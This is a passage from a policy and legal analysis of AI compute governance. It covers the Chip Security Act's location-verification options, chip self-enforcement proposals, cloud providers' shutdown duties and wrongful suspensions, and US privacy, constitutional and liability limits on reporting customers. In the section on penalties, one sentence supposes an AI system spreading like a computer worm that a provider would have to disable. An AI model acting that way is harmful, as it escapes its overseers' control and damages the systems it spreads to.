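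The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Reports conflict on what the bill would require. Asianet Newsable, using a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that it would require location verification. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that it would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

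ZDNet Korea's account is closer than Asianet Newsable's to the committee's text, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. The text requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination, but a periodic on-site audit qualifies. Asianet Newsable is right only in the looser sense that an audit also establishes where a chip is.

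On 28 June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists these ways to verify that chips have not gone astray:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another trusted organisation that it can account for all its chips
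- location checks using a landmark server
- any other mechanism that gives the Commerce Secretary significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

An American company that certified its own chips would also have to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a written statement from Microsoft, for example, but require electronic checks from a small data-centre company in Malaysia.

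| Version | Are electronic location checks compulsory? | Deadline for the main requirement | Reports of suspected diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Location verification is compulsory, but the method is open | 180 days | Compulsory for holders of a licence or other authorisation |
| House draft, July 2025 | No, audits or certifications can replace them | 1 year | Compulsory for holders of a licence or other authorisation |
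| Committee version, March 2026 | No | 1 year | Compulsory |
| Defence bill amendment, June 2026 | No | 1 year | Commerce may require them |

The last two versions also change when a company must report. The original bill required a report when a company had credible information that something was wrong. Under the later texts, a company would report when its checks could not confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to fix any fault. This would cover chips that do not respond as well as known diversions, but would probably also produce many false alarms. The June text would let Commerce omit this reporting duty.

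### Duties, deadlines and waivers

The June text of the Act would require Commerce to mandate verification for chips that a company exports or transfers abroad, and to ask the public which companies should be responsible. A foundry such as TSMC would have no duty unless it also designed the chips. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or, on the most natural reading, to chips already abroad unless someone moved or transferred them again. News agencies have described the Act more specifically, as a duty on chipmakers. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen of Reuters, for example, wrote in November 2026 that chipmakers would have to track their processors and notify the government of suspected diversion.

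Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user, and require designers, manufacturers, distributors and exporters to supply the necessary information. This would give inspectors the list they need for random checks. The June text permits this record but does not require it. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reasonably argues that it should be compulsory.

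Commerce would have 210 days after the Act became law to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to make them final. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the main requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements and up to two more to require them, so stronger checks might not come until the end of 2030.

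Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits because companies could prepare for them. Advance notice would help a dishonest company borrow chips or build copies to replace missing ones. The June text allows Commerce to require surprise inspections but does not oblige it to do so.

The Commerce Secretary could waive any requirement after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The Secretary would have to conclude that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing export-control powers could not deal adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. Congress would have to receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. These conditions would make a waiver difficult to justify on cost alone.

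The Senate version of the defence bill was also due to include the Chip Security Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 4 December 2026, Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act. Her unnamed sources said the Act had changed very little. She described a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is consistent with the choice of methods in the June text. Lawmakers had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had passed the final bill.

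### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks (hidden ways to bypass a device's security) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia chips had no backdoors or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely) and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

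The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to the location checks in the original bill, warning that they could endanger the systems the chips power, including those in allied countries. The concern is legitimate, because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something more to examine for flaws. The risk depends on what the software can do, so a program that can only sign a number is much less dangerous than one that can change the chip's settings.

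Supporters of location checks emphasise this difference. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as effective and not invasive, and point out that it uses a function advanced chips already have. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate discussed earlier. The checks can also be designed so that the chip discloses very little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, calculates its own distance and discloses only that it is in a permitted area.

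ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to check whether a chip reached its declared destination. GeoComply has a commercial interest in location checks, but the Super Micro allegations fit this account.

China nevertheless had some reason to worry about remote control. The original bill would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include switching them off. The June text omits such methods and states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce may be able to require them under other powers.

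It has become much harder to argue that tracking is technically impossible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Representative Bill Foster, who said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could do it. Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

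Nvidia's products support Foster's account. The company has confirmed that it is developing location software, starting with Blackwell chips, that measures delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers. Its fleet-management software was originally optional. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

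In his 2025 statement, Reber distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the customer manages. Fleet Intelligence is still not a backdoor if customers know about it, but it is no longer optional for those neoclouds. It will also work best on companies that cooperate, because a smuggler can leave the chips disconnected from Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia would then have to notice that they were missing.

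### Chips that enforce limits themselves

Some researchers want chips to restrict their own use as well as report their location. One proposal would allow a chip to work at full speed only while its owner held a valid digital licence. If the licence lasted 90 days and the seller refused to renew it after the chip was diverted, the chip would become slow or useless within that period. This could deter smugglers far more than a location check, but it would effectively give the seller a kill switch. A fault in the licensing system could also disable an honest customer's data centre.

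Another proposal would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A limit near the remote access rule's threshold, about 758 H100s, would make training a leading model impractically slow, but a group of chips that size could still run finished models for many users. A limit low enough to prevent that use would also make the chips much less valuable to lawful buyers. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken any such limit.

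*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further, proposing a secure processor that would accompany each AI chip and enforce agreed rules on its use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably add location checks to such a device in less than a year. But if the device were really secure, governments would have less need to know where the chip was, because the device would enforce the rules anywhere.

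These controls are still at the research stage, and no company appears to sell an AI chip that uses them to enforce export rules. They would need much better protection against tampering than a location check does, since a smuggler who defeated them would regain the chip's full power. The June version of the Chip Security Act would not require any of them.

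## Security, suspension and shutdown by cloud providers

A cloud provider owns its machines, so it can stop a customer's work by disconnecting them, without special chips. A law could require the provider to do this in certain cases, and to protect the models that customers store with it. A mistaken shutdown is more serious than a mistaken report because it can stop an innocent company's business, not just waste an official's time.

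### SB 1047's rules for computing clusters

California nearly adopted a shutdown duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 applied mainly to developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a large "computing cluster". The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the same speed and connection thresholds for a cluster as Executive Order 14110. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which until 2027 meant mainly a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have needed written procedures to:

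- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
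- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models

The federal draft of January 2024 targeted foreign customers, while the bill's rules also covered American ones. But the bill did not expressly require the names of a customer's owners, so a front company could have passed the checks more easily. Legislators also changed the customer assessment. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), required providers to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, not train one.

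Operators would have struggled to tell when their duties began. The bill set no time period, and a customer with relatively few chips can reach 10^26 operations by keeping them long enough. The cost test made this harder, because a small fall in rental prices could take a customer outside the rules. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so it would cost $105 million at $1.50 an hour but $98 million at $1.40.

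The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they should do so, who could order it, or what notice and appeal the customer would have. Its duties for developers were more detailed. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against a violation, which might have been one way to obtain a shutdown order.

| Subject | Developer of a covered model | Operator of a computing cluster |
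|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model, including against sophisticated attackers | No specific duty |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | No specific duty |
| Shutdown | Have the ability, describe when it would use it, and consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Have the ability |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |

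If thieves had copied a model from a rented data centre, the bill would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. A provider that noticed the theft first would have had no duty under the bill to tell the attorney general, and the developer would have needed a contract requiring the provider to warn it.

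The penalties for operators were also small. A first fine of $50,000 might be no more than the cost of investigating one large customer thoroughly.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not how people used them. That criticism also applies to the cluster rules, since they relied on the same definition. But a rule based on use would have left cloud providers with little to check. The bill let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an employee's, which partly addressed the privacy objections civil-liberties groups had made to the federal draft.

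### Security as a condition of getting chips

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered data-centre companies easier access to chips if they met security conditions. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a "universal" authorisation covering many countries. Others could apply for a "national" one, which covered a single country.

BIS required applicants to have a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a record of having met them. The applicant, its parent companies and its subsidiaries could not have ties, including joint research, to restricted foreign military and intelligence bodies. They also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

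The rule allowed an approved company to store the weights of the most advanced models at facilities in allied countries. Elsewhere, the company could use only facilities owned or operated by companies from allied countries, and these facilities had to meet more detailed security guidelines by 15 January 2026. It could not store the weights in Macau or in any country under an arms embargo.

Approved companies would have reported their chips to BIS every six months and opened their records to on-site reviews. Holders of a national authorisation would also have listed their current customers. When they applied, they had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring reply times to nearby secure servers.

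A company that broke these conditions risked losing its supply of chips, which most data-centre owners would fear far more than a $50,000 fine. But the conditions applied only to companies that wanted the authorisation, and a provider with data centres only in the United States did not need it, however valuable the models it stored. The H200 rule of January 2026 still requires sellers to describe a Chinese buyer's physical security, which is much weaker than a common standard.

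### European rules on security and continuity

The EU's NIS2 directive requires providers of cloud and data-centre services to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The theft of a leading model from a provider's systems would probably qualify, because an incident can be significant if it causes considerable damage to others. The provider would have to report the theft, which SB 1047 did not require of providers.

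A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires cloud companies that are critical to the financial sector to manage technology risks and regularly test how they respond to incidents. Neither law requires a provider to find out whether a customer is training a dangerous model.

The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would not change that, judging by the European Commission's explanation in *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission proposed the Act on 3 June 2026, mainly to expand Europe's data-centre capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the Commission warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services.

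The Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services sold to the public sector. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that it need not report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
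| 2 | Operating staff in the EU and a cybersecurity certificate; a foreign-controlled provider must ensure continuity and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, except for providers from approved countries that cannot force them to disrupt services |
| 4 | EU ownership and control without that exception, plus effective control over all software |

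These security duties are designed partly to prevent shutdowns ordered from abroad. An American provider that wanted a level 2 contract would have to show that US export controls could not interrupt the service, which looks difficult while the provider remains subject to American law. But Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* says American companies with separate European operations may reach level 2 or possibly level 3.

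The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on the Act on 11 November 2026. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The draft would also require private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and health, to assess whether their most important activities need level 2 or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq.

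### How providers suspend customers now

Cloud providers already suspend customers under their terms of service, without a court order or a specific law. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibited such use, and hired a law firm and a technical consultancy to investigate. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

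The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

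Microsoft took 50 days from the first report to announce the suspension. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites *Guardian* reporting that the unit had by then moved its data to Amazon's cloud. If the 29-day training run described earlier had started on the day of the first report, it would have finished three weeks before Microsoft acted. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may need outside evidence before it can suspend anyone, and a customer can use the delay to finish its work or move to another provider.

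A 2026 case involves AI computing more directly. In November, the US government put Megaspeed and its units, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia, on the Entity List. DayOne, a data-centre landlord, then told lenders it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February.

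Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough to power about 14,000 H100s, not counting cooling. DayOne reportedly planned to finish terminating the lease within 90 days. If that many chips ran at 40% utilisation for the full 90 days, they could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. A colocation landlord can cut off the power but cannot permanently disable its tenant's chips. The tenant still owns the machines and may move them somewhere harder to inspect.

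DayOne had commercial reasons to act. It had put a US share sale on hold, and the same sources said it would have to remove all links to Megaspeed to convince investors. Banks and investors can therefore push a landlord to end a contract even without an official order.

Chip sellers can try to influence these decisions too. Nvidia told some cloud companies in a financing scheme that they could rent its chips only to customers it approved, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Some of the companies objected that they should choose their own customers. Under such a contract, a developer might lose access because of a decision by a chip seller it had no agreement with.

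### What happens after a wrongful shutdown

On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for more than three million users. Google restored access within about nine minutes, but Railway's service took almost eight hours to recover. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that the storage, machines and network had to be restarted separately.

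The failure also cut users off from software that was still running outside Google Cloud, at Amazon and in Railway's own facilities. Railway's network relied on a program hosted on Google Cloud to find its customers' software. Saved copies of the software's locations kept it reachable for a while, but users lost access when the copies expired.

Railway says the suspension was incorrect and that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users. The two accounts conflict on whether Railway received a warning. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the incident.

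A smaller customer may find it harder to get help. Google Cloud repeatedly suspended SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, could not retrieve the information Google's support staff needed because the first suspension had locked him out of his account. Boing Boing's *Google Cloud's kafkaesque bureaucracy* (2025) quotes him as writing that he was "never told why" it happened.

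A developer's loss from a mistaken shutdown depends largely on what happens to its stored data. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, or $4.8 million a day. If it still has to pay during an eight-hour interruption, it loses $1.6 million of computing time, plus any work done since it last saved the model. If the provider deleted the saved model 20 days into the work, the developer would lose $96 million of computation. If the provider kept the data but rented the chips to someone else, the developer might wait weeks to resume.

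The developer would probably bear most of this loss, because cloud contracts commonly limit the provider's liability to service credits or recent fees and exclude lost profits. Railway publicly took responsibility for choosing Google and relying on it so heavily, but its customers had lost service too. SB 1047 did not specifically require compensation for a customer whom an operator shut down by mistake.

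### Penalties for failing to act

A new legal duty could make mistaken suspensions more common. If a provider pays a penalty for serving a dangerous customer but nothing for suspending an innocent one, it will suspend when:

*p* × *F* > *m* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the customer is breaking the rules, *F* is the expected penalty for continuing to serve a customer who breaks them, *m* is the profit the provider loses by suspending, and *C* is the compensation it owes an innocent customer. The innocent customer's loss affects the provider's decision only through *C*.

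Suppose the penalty is $10 million, the provider would lose $50,000 in profit, and an innocent customer would lose $2 million.

| Compensation the provider owes | Suspicion at which it suspends |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.5% |
| $200,000 | Above about 2.5% |
| $2 million | Above about 17% |

Without compensation, the provider would suspend a customer even if about 199 out of 200 similar customers were innocent. This resembles the excessive reporting by banks, but here each mistake harms a customer directly. The same penalty would not make the provider suspend a customer that brought in $20 million of profit, because paying the penalty would cost less than losing that profit. Small companies could therefore lose access on weak evidence while the customers most able to train a leading model kept theirs.

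The greater the possible harm, the less suspicion is needed to justify a shutdown. In this example, if a violation would cause $20 million of damage, suspension is worthwhile only when suspicion exceeds about 9%, but 0.2% is enough if the damage would be $1 billion. Making the provider pay full compensation in the $1 billion case would discourage a necessary shutdown.

Some chip sellers have already reacted this way to the remote access rule, reportedly refusing to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers. The reported halt in Nvidia server shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia is weaker evidence of overreaction, because many of those shipments now need licences. But suppliers are also unsure about the procedure. "No one knows how to apply for this license", a cloud executive told the *Financial Times*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments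 to Southeast Asia*.

Government orders can have the same effect. In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disabled that model and another, Mythos 5, for all customers, which it said was "to ensure compliance" (quoted in Ayub, 2026, *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call*). The company presumably could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly and reliably enough. A cloud provider that received a similar order might also have to choose between suspending too many customers and breaking the law.

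A statute could reduce these errors by distinguishing emergencies from ordinary violations. Heim and colleagues give the example of a provider disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, where advance notice would allow more damage. A missing ownership document is much less urgent, so the customer could have two weeks to supply it. In both cases, the statute could require the provider to preserve stored data, give reasons and offer a way to appeal without using the suspended account.

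In the most serious cases, an official could order the shutdown and an independent reviewer could examine the order within a day or two. If the order proved wrong, the government could compensate the customer. The provider would then have no reason to delay an urgent shutdown for fear of a lawsuit, and the customer would not have to pay for the government's mistake.

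## Privacy, constitutional and cross-border limits

A customer may never learn that its cloud provider has told the government about its work, whereas it would notice a shutdown at once. US privacy law restricts what providers can give the government, and the Constitution restricts what the government can demand. Providers with customers abroad must also obey foreign laws, some of which may forbid what US law requires.

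### Customer records

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 sets the most direct limit. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, applies to companies that offer the public a "remote computing service", which includes renting out processing power over a network. These companies must not knowingly give a governmental entity any record about a customer, even one that reveals none of the customer's data. A cloud provider therefore cannot voluntarily send BIS a list of everyone who rents more than 10,000 chips.

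The U.S. Code (2010) lists exceptions. A provider can disclose records if the customer consents, if disclosure is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's property, or if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A provider that saw a customer about to attack hospital computers could probably rely on the emergency exception, but a large training run is not an emergency in itself.

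Otherwise the government needs legal process, and the requirements become stricter as the information becomes more revealing.

| Information | Examples | What the government normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber details | Name, address, session times, means of payment | A subpoena, which an agency can issue itself if a statute allows |
| Other records | Power readings, volume of network traffic | A court order |
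| Contents | Code, training data, model weights | A warrant |

To get the court order, officials must give specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. An agency that suspected a developer of breaking a purely civil reporting law could subpoena the provider for the developer's name and payment details, but could not use this kind of order to get the developer's power readings.

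The Act does not bind every supplier. A chip seller provides no remote computing service, so it can tell BIS who its buyers are. A colocation landlord is probably outside the Act too, since it rents out space and power. *Privacy*, a legal guide by the digital-rights group EFF, explains that providers can also give records to private parties. The Act therefore does not stop a data centre from answering a chip seller's questions about its customers, and the remote access rule depends on those answers. The central body that Seferis and Fist propose might receive reports more easily if it were private. However, a court could treat a private body that collects reports for the government as part of the government, as a federal appeals court did in 2016 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

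Congress could make routine reports lawful by adding an exception to the Stored Communications Act (SCA), as it did when it required providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor a state can create an exception, because agency rules and state laws cannot override a federal statute. California's SB 1047 would have made cluster operators give their records to the attorney general on request, but for a provider covered by the SCA, a request without a subpoena would not have been enough.

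BIS had an answer to this objection when it proposed reports on AI training in January 2024, because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president demand reports on certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The SCA also protects providers that act under a "statutory authorization", a phrase Congress added in 2002, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. If IEEPA is such an authorisation, a provider could file the reports safely. But the protection covers authorisations under the SCA's own chapter, and courts usually put a specific prohibition above a general power. Allison and Triolo also warned that heavy use of IEEPA could invite lawsuits that weaken US sanctions, which rest on the same law.

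Without a new statute, customer consent is the safest legal basis for reporting. A provider could require any customer above a threshold to agree to reporting in its contract. If the government had made every provider insist on that term, however, a court might still ask whether the customer had freely consented.

### Searches of business records

An Act of Congress must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Two banking cases from the 1970s support reporting duties. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions. The banks were parties to the transactions, and the rules described exactly what they had to report. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a man accused of illegally distilling whiskey could not object when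 the government subpoenaed his banks, because the records belonged to the banks.

*Miller* is an example of the "third-party doctrine", under which people cannot claim constitutional privacy for facts they have chosen to share with someone else (Reason, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). The doctrine seems to fit a company that rents chips from a cloud provider, because the company tells the provider its name and orders a known amount of computing power. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would work much like the $10,000 threshold for cash.

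Later cases are less favourable to the government. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this down because owners could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The decision protected the hotels' own rights, regardless of their guests' rights, and left in place the duty to keep a register. By the same reasoning, a law can require a cloud provider to keep usage records, but officials should normally have to give the provider a chance to object before they inspect them.

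*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company, even though the company holds the data. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that protection to two hours of location data held by Google. The vote was 6–3, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

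Neither decision is about companies that rent computing power. A developer that orders 100,000 chips negotiates a contract and gets an itemised bill, which does not reveal anyone's movements. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) says *Chatrie* leaves other important questions to the lower courts, and how the Fourth Amendment applies to detailed workload logs could become one of them. An expert might learn from such logs about research methods that the developer never chose to disclose to its provider.

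The best precedent against routine reports is a court ruling on home rentals. A 2018 New York City law required Airbnb and similar companies to report every month on all their local hosts. A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, finding that it was probably an unreasonable search of the companies' records. The judge gave heavy weight to the law's breadth, since it covered every host whether or not the city suspected anything. A duty to send BIS a file on every foreign customer would resemble New York's law, while a duty to report only the few dozen customers that exceed 10^26 operations is much narrower. In *Shultz*, Justice Lewis Powell voted to uphold the bank reports but warned that extending them significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

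A foreign developer has a weaker Fourth Amendment claim than an American one. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. But after *Patel*, an American provider can assert its own rights in the records, whoever the customer is.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres display notices about state-funded abortions. The Court distinguished these notices from "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's own services, which the government can more easily require.

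A report to an agency raises fewer problems than a public notice because it does not make the company deliver the government's message to its customers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting the shares it managed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, emphasising that the commission was the only audience. Tax returns and customs declarations would be hard to defend if every factual report to the government needed an exceptional justification.

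However, a duty to report to an agency can still be unconstitutional. California required social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and the attorney general would publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that this was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had reached a similar conclusion about confidential reports to the attorney general on risks to children.

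The content of the report therefore matters at least as much as who reads it. A provider can tell from its bills that a customer used 70 million chip-hours, but a statement that the customer's model is dangerous is an opinion, and perhaps a controversial one. Egan and Heim's proposal to report "high-risk" customers is therefore more open to a compelled-speech objection than a fixed threshold, unless the government defines "high-risk" by facts that a provider can look up. Supporters could reply that banks have had to report their suspicions for decades, and that no court appears to have struck down that requirement as compelled speech.

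A rule that forbids a provider from telling its customer about a report also limits speech. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar ban for national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, partly because the recipient could ask a court to review the ban. A ban on disclosing a compute report would be easier to defend if it ended after a set period.

### Liability for what customers do

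Instead of requiring reports, a government could let victims sue the supplier when a customer causes harm. The Supreme Court has made such lawsuits difficult. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

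The Court reached a similar result for manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, and the Court unanimously found that this did not amount to aiding the dealers' crimes. A chip designer whose distributors sell to smugglers is in a closely similar position, although the Court was applying a statute about guns.

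*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned Cox, an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their fees while disconnecting customers who did not pay. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged it or tailored its service to it. All nine justices agreed with the result, although Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on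 Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined.

Under *Cox*, if a developer trains a model on pirated books, the company renting out the chips is not liable for the infringement merely because it continued the rental after an author complained. *Cox* does not apply directly to other harms, such as a cyberattack, but a court would probably find its reasoning and that of *Taamneh* persuasive.

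None of these cases prevents Congress from giving suppliers specific duties. In *Taamneh*, the Court pointed out that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal purposes. A statute can create such a duty, and the government then has to prove much less.

| | Duty set by statute | Liability for aiding a wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier did | Failed to check, report or refuse as the law required | Helped someone else commit a wrong |
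| Must the customer have done wrong? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Must the supplier have meant to help? | Only if the statute says so | Usually |
| Who normally brings the case | An agency | A victim or a prosecutor |

A cloud provider that fails to report a run of 10^26 operations has broken its reporting duty even if the model turns out to be harmless, just as a bank breaks its duty when it fails to report an honest customer's $20,000 cash deposit. If the provider files the report and the customer later uses the model in a crime, the provider has met its duty and has not necessarily aided the crime. Export law works the same way. A chip seller that ships despite a high probability of diversion can violate the EAR, and it cannot defend itself by citing *Cox*, because knowledge is enough for a violation under the regulations.

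Suppliers may worry that a new duty would lead to lawsuits. In many states, a plaintiff can use a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a provider's reports would show what it knew about a customer. Congress could state that a breach leads only to the penalties in the statute. It could also protect providers from lawsuits by the customers they report, as it has done for banks.

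### Claims over chips and data centres abroad

US export controls can apply to a chip throughout its life. They cover American goods and many foreign goods made with American technology, including advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. WilmerHale says that with the remote access rule, BIS appears to also claim authority over a service that companies outside the United States provide with those chips.

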